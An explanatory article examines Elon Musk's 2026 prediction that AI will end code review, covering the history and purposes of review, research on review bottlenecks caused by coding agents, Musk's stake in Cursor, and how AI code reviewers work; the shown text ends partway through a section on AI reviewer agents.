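# Elon Musk's prediction that AI will end code review

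## What did Musk say, and what is code review?

In code review, someone other than the author checks a proposed change to a computer program before it is added. The practice is routine at most software companies. In March 2026 Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, predicted on his social network X that code review would soon disappear. News sites reported the remark as a forecast about programmers' jobs, and some said that Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, was already automating the work.

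Musk was replying to Logan Kilpatrick of Google. Kilpatrick leads Google AI Studio and the Gemini API, through which outside programmers use Google's AI models, according to Sequoia Capital's *Google DeepMind’s Logan Kilpatrick*. Kilpatrick had written that "the bottleneck has so quickly moved from code generation to code review" that he found it "a bit jarring". Musk replied: "Even code review will swiftly become a thing of the past." Both posts appear in The CSR Journal's *Elon Musk Foresees AI Taking Over Code Review Jobs from Software Engineers*, which adds that Musk did not explain his reasoning. He gave no date beyond "swiftly". The article is undated, but it describes a Cursor product released on 5 March 2026, so it must be later than that.

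Kilpatrick's point in the exchange was close to common knowledge by then. Gergely reported in *The Pulse* that engineering directors had been talking about the same shift since January, and an engineer writing for Google Cloud made the point again in April. In an 11 March story about outages at Amazon, Fortune (2026) quoted the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik, who warned that AI assistants could disrupt how a company writes, checks and deploys its code. Olejnik objected to "speed for its own sake", not to using AI, which he thought nobody could stop.

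### What the coverage added

Musk's eleven-word reply does not mention jobs, engineers or AI, though the context leaves little doubt that he meant AI. The reference to jobs comes from the headline and adds to his claim, because an occupation can continue after one of its tasks disappears. Programmers spend only part of their week on review, and a company that stopped doing reviews might cut staff or have the same people build more software.

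Musk has made similar predictions elsewhere. On Joe Rogan's podcast in late 2025, he predicted that AI would take over any job that consists of "someone at a computer doing something" "like lightning". eWeek's *Elon Musk Predicts AI ‘Tsunami’ Will Purge Desk Jobs* also quotes him as expecting high demand for jobs, "but not necessarily the same jobs". He probably holds the opinion that the headline attributes to him, but his post does not express it.

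The news site NewsBytes misreported Kilpatrick's side of the exchange, writing that Kilpatrick said AI is getting good at checking code. The post that Musk answered doesn't include that claim. It suggests roughly the opposite, since work would be less likely to pile up at review if AI were already checking code well enough to rely on.

The coverage also quotes Jonas Nelle, an engineering lead at Cursor, who says that humans are not "completely out of the picture". The Hans India's *Cursor launches ‘Automations’ to let AI coding agents run tasks independently* shows that Nelle was talking to the news site TechCrunch about a new product, not replying to Musk, although his quote is printed a few paragraphs below Musk's prediction.

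The product was Cursor Automations, which the company launched on 5 March. It manages coding agents, which are AI systems that write and test code over many steps with little or no prompting. Until then, a programmer would typically give an agent an instruction, watch it work, read the result and give the next instruction, which is hard to do when dozens of agents are running at once. Automations starts an agent whenever a chosen event occurs, such as the arrival of new code, a message in the office chat program Slack or a timer running out, according to Digital Watch's *Cursor launches tool to automate agentic coding workflows*. Nelle's full remark was about this change in how work starts. He said that people "aren't always initiating" and that the system calls them in "at the right points in this conveyor belt".

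Automations does some code review. Cursor already sold Bugbot, an AI reviewer that automatically checks new code for bugs, and Gülen (2026), in *Cursor’s new Automations launch reimagines agentic coding*, reported that the company had extended it to security audits and more thorough checks. Josh Ma, another engineering lead there, said that letting the system use more computation on a change had helped find harder problems. Other uses have little to do with review. One agent searches the server logs when an alarm reports a fault in a running service, and another sends the company's chat a weekly summary of changes.

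Cursor announced that Automations could "catch and fix everything from style nits and inconsistencies" to security holes and slowdowns. Help Net Security's *Cursor Automations turns code review and ops into background tasks* describes something more modest. The security agent runs each time new code reaches the main branch, which is the shared version of the program, and it sends serious findings to Slack without delaying anyone's work. Because it checks code that has already been added, it supplements code review and does not replace it. A second agent estimates how risky each proposed change is. This matters more for Musk's prediction, since a project could use the estimates to decide which changes a person must see. Still, the launch shows what Cursor hopes to sell and is little evidence of whether its customers had stopped reviewing code.

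### One change, from diff to merge

It helps to follow a single small change through the process. Suppose that an online shop promises free delivery on orders of £50 or more. A customer whose order comes to exactly £50 complains about a delivery charge. A programmer at the shop, Ana, finds the cause: the program asks whether the total is more than 50, when it should ask whether the total is 50 or more. She corrects the line in her own working copy, and her tools produce a diff, the list of lines that the change adds, removes or alters:

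```
- if order_total > 50:
+ if order_total >= 50:
      delivery_charge = 0
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign the new one. The third line has not changed and is there for context.

Ana then opens a pull request, a proposed change submitted for review, with a description of what the change does and why, and space for discussion. Opening it usually triggers automated tests, small programs that run the shop's code on known cases and compare the results with the right answers. Ana's change passes, but this doesn't show that she fixed the fault. The faulty version had also passed, because nobody had written a test for an order of exactly £50.

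A colleague, Ben, reads the diff and comments on particular lines. He asks Ana to add the missing test, so that the fault cannot come back unnoticed. He also raises a problem that the diff does not show. A customer might use a £10 voucher on £55 of goods. Ben remembers that the shop's advertisements promise free delivery based on the basket's value before any voucher, and he suspects that the program uses the total after the voucher. Ana confirms this and changes the calculation. The pull request now shows the new diff, and Ben reads it again.

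When Ben is satisfied, he approves the change, and his approval is recorded separately from his comments. Many projects block a change until at least one person other than the author has approved it, and comments don't count as approval. Some also name code owners, the people or teams who must approve any change to a given part of the program. If the payments team owned the file that Ana edited, Ben's approval would not be enough. A project can also cancel an approval if the author changes the code afterwards, so that the new code isn't accepted without review.

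The last step is the merge, which adds the change to the shared version of the program. Customers may get the new version minutes or weeks later, depending on how the company releases its software.

All this took Ben perhaps 15 minutes, for a one-line correction. The valuable part was finding the voucher problem, which he did by knowing something about the business.

### Where the practice came from

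Formal code review is about fifty years old. In 1976 Michael Fagan of IBM published a method called inspection, which was very different from Ben's fifteen-minute review. About four people took part, each with a set role: a moderator, the program's designer, the programmer who wrote the code and a tester. They studied the material in advance, then met for up to about two hours. One of them went through the code aloud while the rest looked for errors. They recorded each error's type and seriousness but did not discuss how to fix it, because that would take up the meeting. The programmer made the corrections later, and the moderator checked them.

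Inspections found errors, but they were expensive and took a lot of organising. A less formal practice spread in the 2000s. Volunteers on open-source projects, many of whom never met, had long emailed each other changes for comment. Companies then built web tools for the same purpose, and the hosting service GitHub, which opened in 2008, made the pull request familiar to millions of programmers. One colleague reading a diff at a convenient time replaced the meeting and its assigned roles.

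This version of review is newer than many programmers assume. A veteran engineer told Jain (2026), in *How to Kill the Code Review*, that the practice was not ubiquitous until around 2012 to 2014. Jain's essay came out on 3 March 2026, around the time of Musk's remark, and unlike Musk, he gives reasons. He points out that teams shipped software for decades without reading every line, and that people could not keep up with review even when people wrote all the code. He describes pull requests that wait for days, approvals from colleagues who have barely looked at the code, and reviewers who skim 500-line diffs because they have their own work to do.

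One engineer's memory is weak evidence for a date, and practice varied a lot between companies. Still, the general point seems sound. Software existed long before the pull request, so it isn't absurd to think it could exist afterwards. The history is a less reliable guide to what would happen if review stopped now, because back then a person had written each line and had at least some idea of what it did.

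### What review is for

Whether code review could disappear depends partly on what it does, which includes more than catching bugs. The standard study is *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges of Modern Code Review* (2013), by Alberto Bacchelli and Christian Bird, who studied code review at Microsoft. They watched and interviewed 17 developers, sorted 570 comments from real reviews by subject, and surveyed 165 managers and 873 programmers.

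People in the study most often gave finding defects as their main reason for doing reviews, but only about 14% of review comments concerned defects, and those were mostly small logic errors. The largest group, about 29%, were suggestions for improving code that already worked, such as using clearer names, simplifying the structure or removing unused parts. Review also spread knowledge around a team, since reviewers learned about parts of the program they had not written and authors learned from the reviewers. A reviewer has to understand what a change does and why anyone wants it before saying anything useful, and the developers in the study found this the hardest part.

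Ana's pull request had some of each. The voucher error was a defect that Ben could see only because he understood what the delivery rule was for. The extra test improved the code. Ana learned about the promise in the advertisements, and Ben learned where the program calculates delivery.

Comment counts are a limited measure. One comment that prevents customers from being overcharged may matter more than fifty about names, and a reviewer who reads a change, learns from it and approves it without comment adds nothing to the count. The study also looked at only one company, more than a decade ago. Still, it is evidence that review does more than catch bugs.

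In March 2026 the engineer David Poll used a similar point to argue against the claim that review is a bottleneck. Poll, as quoted in *Fragments* (Fowler, 2026), accepts that reviewers catch bugs but thinks this role gets far too much weight. In his view, reviewers answer the question "Should this be part of my product?" Martin Fowler, a long-standing writer on software design, nearly agrees and says he sees review mainly as a way to keep a program's code healthy.

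If Poll is right, an AI reviewer could find every bug in a change and still leave the main question unanswered. The shop's program might apply the delivery rule perfectly when the shop no longer wants it. I don't think this settles the matter against Musk, since an AI system that knew the shop's plans well enough might also judge whether the shop still wants the rule. But it would need much more than the diff, and somebody would have to be willing to let it decide.

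The argument about the purpose of code review continued into the autumn. Houck (2026) argued in *What are code reviews even for?* that AI had only exposed the parts of code review that people had been neglecting, and had not broken it. Rachel Laycock, the chief technology officer of the consultancy Thoughtworks, had disagreed with Brian Houck on a conference panel. In *Maybe We Shouldn't Be Reviewing All This Code*, an essay of 2 September, Laycock (2026) suggested that the trouble may come from using review to solve the wrong problems. Her position is quite different from Musk's, but both imply that much current review need not happen.

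Musk's sentence can be read in two ways. He may have meant that people will stop reading changes because AI reviewers will read them instead. A machine would then replace Ben, but review would continue, since something other than the author would still check each change before the merge. Or he may have meant that nothing will check the changes, because AI will write code so reliably that a second look is a waste of time. The first reading fits the conversation better, because Kilpatrick had been writing about a queue, which an AI reviewer would be enough to clear. The phrase "a thing of the past" fits the second, as does something Musk had said a month earlier.

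### Musk's other forecasts about programming

Musk had been predicting the end of ordinary programming for some time. In 2025, he compared writing software to painting in a reply on X to Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. He wrote that a portrait once took a professional several days, but people can now take a picture of themselves in an instant. Some people still paint, he added, but the activity is "recreational, rather than functional". He gave no date more specific than "the fairly near future". The Mainstream's *Elon Musk Says AI Has Removed the Hard Work from Coding* (2025) gives the reply in full.

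Musk made his next, more specific forecast at a staff meeting of his AI company xAI, which published the video in February 2026. He said that things might reach a point "maybe even by the end of this year" where people "don't even bother doing coding". In a Reuters report on 11 February, Babu and Hu quote his explanation: "The AI just creates the binary directly."

The binary is the form of a program that a computer's processor runs, a long string of numbers. Programmers rarely write it themselves. They write source code, which is text in a programming language, like the three lines of Ana's diff, and a program called a compiler translates it into a binary. Musk's idea was that AI could produce the binary directly, without source code. In the longer quotation that NDTV printed, he adds that AI could make a more efficient binary than any compiler can, and calls traditional coding "an intermediate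 step" that would probably not be needed by the end of 2026.

If this happened, code review in its present form would end. Ana's correction would exist only as altered numbers in a very large file, and Ben would have nothing he could sensibly read. He could still place a test order for £50 and see what the shop charged, but that would be testing, a different and narrower kind of check. Musk didn't say he had this in mind when he answered Kilpatrick in March, but he may have, and it would explain why he wrote as if review would vanish.

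There are reasons to doubt the forecast, or at least its date. Source code is an intermediate step for the processor, but people and today's coding agents also read it in order to change a program. Woon, an engineer interviewed in Machine Design's *Will AI Replace Programmers?*, agrees with Musk that programming languages may become obsolete, and expects AI to produce machine-level instructions more directly in time. He is not convinced that this will happen by the end of 2026. For now, he says, an engineer still has to guide the AI, review its work and correct its mistakes.

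The forecast circulated again in June. NDTV reported it as something that Musk "has now come out and said" at a conference. Allwork.Space's *Elon Musk Says AI Could Make Coding Obsolete* (2026), published on 9 June, traced the words to the xAI meeting but did not mention that the meeting was four months old. Anyone following the headlines could easily have counted one prediction as two. Allwork.Space paired the forecast with a report from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, that AI now wrote more than 80% of the code merged at the company. That figure shows how much of the writing AI had taken over, but it gives little support to the forecast about binaries, because Anthropic was still merging code that people could read and named human review as one of its remaining bottlenecks.

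At the February meeting, Musk also predicted that Grok Code, xAI's programming model, would become "state of the art" within two to three months. In June, The Next Web's *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* still described Grok as behind its rivals, especially at writing code. One missed date is a reason not to read much into "swiftly", but it does not show that Musk is wrong about the direction, and AI has progressed faster than many sceptics expected.

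### Musk's commercial interest

Musk was also selling the technology he was making predictions about. In early February 2026 SpaceX announced that it would buy xAI, and the two merged that month. Babu and Hu say the deal created a company worth $1.25 trillion. Executives at the February meeting called coding a priority. On 12 March Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and was being rebuilt from the foundations, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). By mid-March only two of his original co-founders remained. The company was also hiring, and two of its recruits came from Cursor, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain* (2026).

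When Musk replied to Kilpatrick, he owned a company that was trying to catch up in AI coding, and he stood to gain if customers believed that people would soon have little to do with code. He had no announced stake in Cursor, and outsiders who wrote articles setting his prediction beside Cursor's product could not have known of any plan to buy the company.

On 21 April, American time, SpaceX announced that it had the right to acquire Cursor later in the year for $60 billion, or else to pay $10 billion. Bloomberg's *SpaceX Has Deal for Right to Acquire Cursor for $60 Billion* (2026) describes the $10 billion as payment for the two companies' work together, while The Next Web calls it a break-up fee. Cursor had not needed a buyer, because it had been close to raising $2 billion from investors at a valuation of $50 billion.

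In June, days after its shares began trading, SpaceX signed a binding agreement to buy Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, for $60 billion in SpaceX stock. The purchase took effect on 14 August, according to The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal*. Cursor kept its name and said that access to SpaceX's computing power would let it build stronger models that cost less to run. SpaceX now earns money from Cursor's coding agents and also from AI code review, through Bugbot and Graphite, a code review software company that Cursor bought in December 2025.

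## Why did review become the slow step?

Coding agents let a team produce far more changes, but people still read code at about the same speed. Before agents, writing a change usually took longer than reviewing it. Armin Ronacher, who created the web framework Flask, says in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that this was easy to miss because changes often sat in a queue until somebody picked them up. The reading itself was quick. If a change took two days to write and half an hour to read, one reviewer could keep up with several authors. An agent may write the same change in twenty minutes, but reading it still takes half an hour.

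### A backlog that grows by ten a week

A team that can review 50 pull requests a week keeps up easily when it receives 40. If its programmers start using agents and 60 arrive each week, the backlog grows by ten a week, reaching 100 after ten weeks and 260 after half a year. If the team reviews the oldest first, a change submitted after ten weeks waits two weeks for a reviewer, and one submitted after half a year waits more than five. Although the team receives only a fifth more than it can handle, the wait keeps growing for as long as the surplus lasts.

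Waiting also creates work. While a pull request sits in the queue, the team merges other changes, and some may alter the same lines. The author then has to update the pull request and somebody has to read it again, so the team reviews fewer than 50 new ones.

When changes arrive faster than a team can review them, it eventually has to review each one less carefully, let the queue grow, or hand some reviews to software. Suppose a careful review takes 30 minutes and the team has 25 hours a week for reviews, enough for 50. It could fit in 60 by cutting each review to 25 minutes, and perhaps nobody would notice the difference. At 150 a week, each would get only ten minutes. If the team lets the queue grow instead, some authors will lose interest in their changes before anyone looks at them. At 60 changes a week, handing ten reviews to software would stop the backlog growing, but would not clear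 the hundred changes already waiting.

The team could also spend more time on review. Five extra hours a week would cover 60 pull requests, but 150 pull requests would need 50 extra hours. Or it could accept fewer changes. Ronacher gives the example of Pi, an open-source project that automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't yet trust. Another project, OpenClaw, had more than 2,500 open pull requests when he wrote.

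### How much more code there is

Anthropic said in March 2026 that code output per engineer at the company had grown 200% in a year, or tripled. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* calls review a bottleneck and says customers report that many pull requests are skimmed rather than read closely. The company doesn't explain how it measured output, and three times as many lines would not necessarily mean three times as many changes. Anthropic also published the figure to introduce an AI reviewer it wanted to sell.

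In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) made a more careful measurement, using the public activity of more than 100,000 GitHub developers and Microsoft's records of who used its Copilot tools. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with someone who had been similarly active exactly a year earlier, because many apparent non-users in the same year may have been using AI privately.

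The researchers then added up the effects of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a programmer, and agents that work alone. Together, these tools raised the number of commits (saved batches of changes) by 180% and the number of pull requests by about 150%. The number of releases, the numbered versions of a program that developers publish, rose by only 30%.

The gap suggests that much of the extra code reaches users slowly or not at all, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from review. The study counts pull requests when someone opens them, and its main results don't measure how long they wait for a reviewer. Projects also test changes and decide what to ship before a release. A project that releases monthly can put three times as many changes into each version without releasing more often. The GitHub data also leave out private company projects,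 where approval rules may be stricter.

To explain the gap, Demirer and colleagues use a model in which each stage of production combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. Suppose the previous stage produces A times as much as before, while people at the next stage do no more work. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, output at the next stage is multiplied by:

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

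Doubling the supply therefore raises output at the next stage by about 43%. Ten times the supply raises it by about 59%, and even an unlimited supply would add almost nothing more. The economists assume that a person normally has to review AI output before it is useful, but they also allow for full automation, where no review is needed and this limit disappears. Musk is in effect predicting full automation for code review, so nobody can use the model to refute him.

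### What one company did about its queue

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines review directly at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set engineers the goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests each merged per month. The company put no limit on their use of AI tools. The study covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

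The company reached its target in the tenth month. An average active developer opened 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61. Because the company had more active developers too, its total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times the earlier level. The number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so there were about twice as many pull requests for each reviewer.

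| Share of pull requests that received | At first | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| A review from at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| A review from an AI reviewer | about 19% | about 84% |

Nearly all of the fall in human review was in reviews with comments, the kind Ben gave Ana. The median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. These figures are what we would expect if people were skimming, but they don't prove it, because a reviewer can read carefully and still approve without comment.

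Careful review did not get faster either. He and colleagues timed changes from the first commit to the end of the pull request. Among changes that a person commented on, the slowest tenth took at least 114 hours at the worst point and at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. Delays across all changes fell in 2026 because more changes skipped this kind of review. Late in the study, the company also began letting software approve some changes.

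The share of pull requests that reverted earlier merged changes did not rise, and authors did not follow their AI-written changes with bug fixes unusually often. This is some evidence that the company lost little by reading less, which counts in Musk's favour. But people tend to revert a change when its fault shows up quickly and the change is easy to undo, so the count misses faults that customers put up with and code that turns out a year later to be hard to modify. He et al. conclude only that they found no sign of a sudden drop in quality. They also studied a single company that was unusually keen on AI, and they treat its productivity gains as an upper bound.

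Two Harvard economists, Fiona Chen and James Stratton, have much broader data, covering 445 million recorded events from 720,542 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. In *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, Woodruff (2026) says their revised paper supports the claim that teams now produce code faster than developers can read it. Woodruff had made that claim in an essay earlier the same week.

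### What engineers report

In November 2026, LeadDev, which runs conferences and a website for engineering managers, published a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe, 325 of whom completed it. The sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells an AI reviewer and gains if companies believe that review is holding them up. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders say the AI agents that...* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 45% of respondents named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Half said pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools, and 67% said pull requests had grown in size. Review had become slower for 38% and faster for 25%.

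About 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written. This can catch slips, but an agent that misunderstood the task may misunderstand it again when it checks the result.

Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. On a related question, 58% said they understood the intent of such code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly checked whether it ran and passed its tests. In addition, 68% said reviewers did not consistently know which changes needed a closer look, and without knowing that, a team cannot safely choose which ones to skim.

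Even so, 82% said that developers still manually reviewed most or all AI-generated code before a merge. That seems hard to reconcile with the company in the previous study, where people commented on only 21% of pull requests. The difference may be partly because some respondents counted a quick look and an approval as manual review. The company had also adopted AI more fully than most, with AI writing about 90% of its pull requests by the end of the study. The survey is only a rough guide to the profession, since it was vendor-sponsored and had a few hundred respondents.

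### Why people cannot simply read faster

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain how AI changes review. The researchers collected 38,709 web articles and Reddit threads, filtered them for relevance, and drew a random sample of 3,100 from 2025 and 2026. They used a language model to label the claims in each one, then built a causal diagram from those claims, largely by hand, with 26 factors and 67 links.

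Most accounts start with the volume of changes. When each reviewer has more changes to read, each change gets less attention and more problems slip through. The load also tires reviewers, which makes them more likely to approve whatever comes next. Spending more of the week on review can make matters worse, because many programmers would rather write code than check it.

AI-written code can also be harder to review, partly because it looks polished. A reviewer who would be wary of clumsy code may relax when the names are clear and the layout is tidy, even if the logic is wrong. There may also be nobody to ask why the code is the way it is. Ben could ask Ana about the voucher, but if an agent had chosen the rule and Ana had accepted it without much thought, he would have had to work out the intention from the code. Reviewers may therefore read more slowly than before. Some respond by treating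 all AI code with suspicion, which in theory helps them catch more mistakes but takes longer.

The practitioners broadly agreed that full automation would get changes through sooner, but they disagreed about its effect on quality. A company's own rules can shorten the wait by requiring a person's approval only for risky changes, or lengthen it by requiring approval for everything. The diagram also contains a loop in which people who review less closely learn less about the program, which makes them worse at reviewing it later.

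All this is a theory based on online posts, and Agarwal and colleagues say they have not tested it. People who post about AI and code review often have strong opinions or a product to sell, and AI may have written some of the posts. The theory is most useful as a list of things to measure.

The researchers turned to opinions because earlier measurements conflicted. Some studies found that AI-written pull requests were larger than human ones, and others found they were smaller. Acceptance rates were lower than for human pull requests in some studies and higher in others, depending partly on the agent.

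Studies disagree about whether people are checking AI's work less. In Agarwal and colleagues' sample of public GitHub projects, more than half of the agent-written changes merged in mid-2025 had no human review. By early 2026 this had fallen towards 14%, about the same as for changes written by people. But a study they cite, by Yu and colleagues, found that individual reviewers approved more and commented less over time. These findings could both be true, since more changes can get a review while each review becomes less thorough.

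The findings also depend on how researchers define review. When a programmer asks an agent for a change and then reads the result, one researcher may count that as a review and another as an author checking their own work. In the GitHub data, this choice alone determines whether agent-written changes get more or less independent review than human-written ones.

### Does the bottleneck support Musk?

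Musk made his prediction in reply to Kilpatrick's remark about a bottleneck, which can be evidence for or against it. One argument in the prediction's favour is that slow steps attract automation. Ronacher compares software to the British textile industry during the industrial revolution. Faster weaving made yarn scarce, and once spinning sped up, the pressure moved to the fibre supply. A company that pays for coding agents and then leaves their work in a queue for weeks has a strong reason to speed up review.

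On the other hand, code waits for review only where people require it. Many companies could end the wait immediately by changing a setting so that merges no longer need approval. They put up with the delay, which suggests that they think review is worth having, and there is more to check as agents write more code. But some companies keep review out of habit or because an auditor expects it, which weakens this argument.

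Ronacher thinks that review "cannot really be automated", although he expects machines to do most of the checking. He reasons that if an agent writes the code, an agent should review it at the same time, so whatever reaches a person will already have passed the best check a machine can give. A person is still needed because machines cannot be accountable, and someone has to understand the code well enough to answer for it. This argument depends on individual people remaining accountable for code. Ronacher notes that in the textile mills, the individual weaver stopped being responsible for a bad piece of cloth, and the factory just replaced the cloth. He accepts that the same could happen in software, but says it isn't clear how.

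So far the pressure to automate has not reduced the amount of reviewing that people do, at least at the company with the doubling target. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, but the total number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times what it had been, so people reviewed more than twice as many as before.

AI reviewers do not seem to have made it easier for people to keep up with pull requests either. Christian Bird, who co-wrote the 2013 study of review at Microsoft, studied review again in November 2026 with Kaia Newman and two colleagues. They interviewed 24 people and surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. According to Pipeline Mag's *AI Review Bots Didn't Shorten the Pull Request Queue, Microsoft Study Finds* (2026), developers said that AI review made their own reviews faster and better, but those who used it had just as much trouble keeping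 up with pull requests as those who did not. This is only a correlation, and the teams with the longest queues may have adopted AI reviewers first.

In the backlog example, if all 60 weekly changes still need a person's approval, an AI reviewer helps only as much as it shortens that person's reading. To remove the person from the queue, a company has to let software approve changes as well as comment on them.

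## How does an AI reviewer check a change?

An AI reviewer usually comments on a pull request and leaves the approval to a person. Anthropic released its version, Code Review, on 9 March 2026. Several AI agents read each change alongside the rest of the program and post the problems they find, but their findings don't approve or block the change. Anthropic said at the launch that an average review took about 20 minutes and cost $15 to $25. Its August 2026 documentation, *Code Review*, gives the same figures and still describes the product as a research preview for business customers.

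### A £50 order and a 50p refund

Suppose Ana, the programmer at the online shop, wants customers to be able to cancel an order and get their money back. She adds three lines to a file called `orders.py`:

```
+ def cancel_order(order):
+     refund(order.payment_id, order.total)
+     order.status = "cancelled"
```

She also adds a test, which passes. It cancels a £50 order and checks that the program requests a refund of 50. To avoid moving real money, the test replaces `refund` with a stand-in that only records what it receives.

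The real `refund` is in another file, `payments.py`. Ana did not change it, so it does not appear in her diff:

```
def refund(payment_id, amount):
    card_company.send_refund(payment_id, pence=amount)
```

The shop stores order totals in pounds, but this function passes the amount on as pence. A customer who cancels a £50 order will get 50p back.

Older automatic checks will probably miss this. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, for example by using a name that doesn't exist. Many compilers also reject text where a function needs a number, but pounds and pence are both numbers. A compiler would reject the mix-up if someone at the shop had thought to define pounds and pence as separate types.

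Ana's test can't catch it either, because she thought `refund` took pounds and built the same mistake into the test. Tests can also miss mistakes in AI-written code. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors* (2026) describes AI-written changes that passed all of a project's tests without making the right fix, when nobody had added a test for that fix.

Static analysis tools examine code without running it and look for known patterns of error. The Clang analyser, for instance, looks for division by zero and variables used before they have a value. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) points out that such tools can find only predefined kinds of defect. No standard rule covers this shop's refunds, for example. *SGCR* (2025) cites research in which static analysis detected at most 16% of the problems that human reviewers found. The tools also raise false alarms, which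 *Trusting the Tool* (2026) gives as a main reason programmers ignore or abandon them.

An AI reviewer can infer from names and nearby code that one number means pounds and another means pence. *uReview* (Roy Choudhary, Mahajan and Bond, 2025) gives a similar example from Uber, which built its own AI reviewer. Uber's style guide recommends a particular library for handling time, but a tool can enforce that only if it can recognize when a whole number represents a time. Uber's engineers found AI much better at this. For simple patterns they still recommend linters, the static analysis tools that enforce style, because linters are accurate, reliable and cheap. *Checkstyle+* (2025) compared the two and found a similar result.

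Many projects use both traditional analysers and AI tools. The widely used data-transfer program curl has for years used static analysers, the strictest compiler settings and fuzzing, which feeds a program huge amounts of odd input to see if it breaks. The project has also added scans by several AI tools, as its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, describes in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026). He considers AI analysers "significantly better" at finding security flaws than any traditional analyser. His scans covered a whole program, though, while an AI reviewer in daily use has to judge one change within minutes.

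### What starts a review

A company using Anthropic's product chooses when reviews run in each repository (the store of a project's code). Reviews can run once when someone opens a pull request, after every push (an upload of further changes), or only on request.

If the shop has chosen one review per pull request, the AI starts reviewing Ana's code when she opens her pull request. Code she pushes afterwards gets no AI review unless somebody comments "@claude review". Before July 2026, that comment also triggered a new review after every later push. It now starts a single review, and anyone who wants the old behaviour has to write "@claude review always".

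The difference affects the cost, since the company pays for each review. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare built its own AI reviewer, and its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) reports that the average change went through 2.7 reviews, including those after corrections. At that rate, a team with 60 pull requests a week would pay Anthropic roughly $2,400 to $4,000 weekly. Half an hour of an engineer's time may well cost more than one AI review, but the team would still need the engineer to approve the change. Cloudflare's own reviews cost $1.19 on average, and half finished within 3 minutes 39 seconds.

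If the company has reached its monthly spending limit, Code Review skips the pull request and posts a comment saying so.

### From the diff to the surrounding code

The reviewer then receives the diff, along with the pull request's title and description. Cloudflare first removes files that are mostly noise, such as lists of a program's exact library versions and tool-generated code. It keeps scripts that change how a database stores information, because they need checking even when a tool wrote them. If the filter removes a file it should have kept, later steps can't find faults in that file.

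Larger changes get a more thorough review. Cloudflare sends a change of ten lines or fewer to two agents and a change of more than 100 lines to at least seven. Anthropic also assigns more agents to large changes. Using fewer agents on small changes saves money, but small changes can do a lot of damage. Anthropic gives the example of a single-line change that would have stopped a service from authenticating its users. The engineer said they would not have caught it alone. Cloudflare gives a full review to any change in files whose names suggest security, but a file called `orders.py` probably would not qualify, so Ana's change would get two agents.

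By default, a diff includes only three unchanged lines on each side of a change, as *LAURA* (2025) notes. That is too little to see Ana's mistake, so an agent has to search the repository for `refund`. The search leads to the function in `payments.py` and also to a line in `returns.py`, the part of the program that handles returned goods:

```
refund(order.payment_id, round(order.total * 100))
```

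Here another programmer has multiplied the total by 100, and Ana has not. One of them is wrong, or the two totals mean different things.

*AACR-Bench* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often a reviewer needs to look this far. It contains 1,505 review comments on 200 pull requests, verified with the help of 80 engineers, and records how much of the program each comment depended on. The diff was enough for 754 comments, 518 needed the rest of the same file, and 233 needed other files or information about the pull request. Ana's fault belongs in the last group. The true share of such faults may be higher, because AI models suggested most of the comments, and both models and people are more likely to miss a fault when the evidence is far from the change.

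Access to the whole repository seems to help. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI found that a model that could search the repository and run code caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms than one that saw only the diff. But giving a model more to read can also make it worse. In *SWE-PRBench*, Kumar (2026) tested eight models, and all did better with the diff and a short summary than with a slightly longer prompt that included extra context. The results may differ because OpenAI's reviewer could choose what to look up, while Kumar gave each model a fixed set of material. That may not fully explain the difference, because Zhang and colleagues' agents also chose what to read, with mixed results. The best of them made far fewer wrong comments than the same model did without searching, but it also found fewer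 of the problems. All three studies used models that are now at least a generation old.

Some of the information a reviewer needs is not in the repository. Cloudflare's system can detect that a change alters the data one program sends to others, but it cannot confirm that all of those programs have been updated. In 2025 Uber's AI reviewer had no access to past pull requests, database layouts or technical documents, so Uber's engineers trusted it to find bugs but not to judge the design of a system. Similarly, Ben spotted the voucher problem he raised earlier by remembering an advertisement.

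A company can write such facts down for the AI. Code Review reads a file named `REVIEW.md` and inserts its contents into every agent's instructions. The shop could add a line there about vouchers and free delivery. Anthropic warns that a long file weakens the rules that matter most, so a company can't simply put everything its staff know into it.

### Hunting for faults

Several of Anthropic's agents then read the material at the same time, each looking for a different kind of problem. By default they look for bugs that would affect users and ignore formatting and missing tests. Anthropic has not published what each agent looks for. The AI researcher Nir Zabari complained about this when the product came out (InfoQ, 2026).

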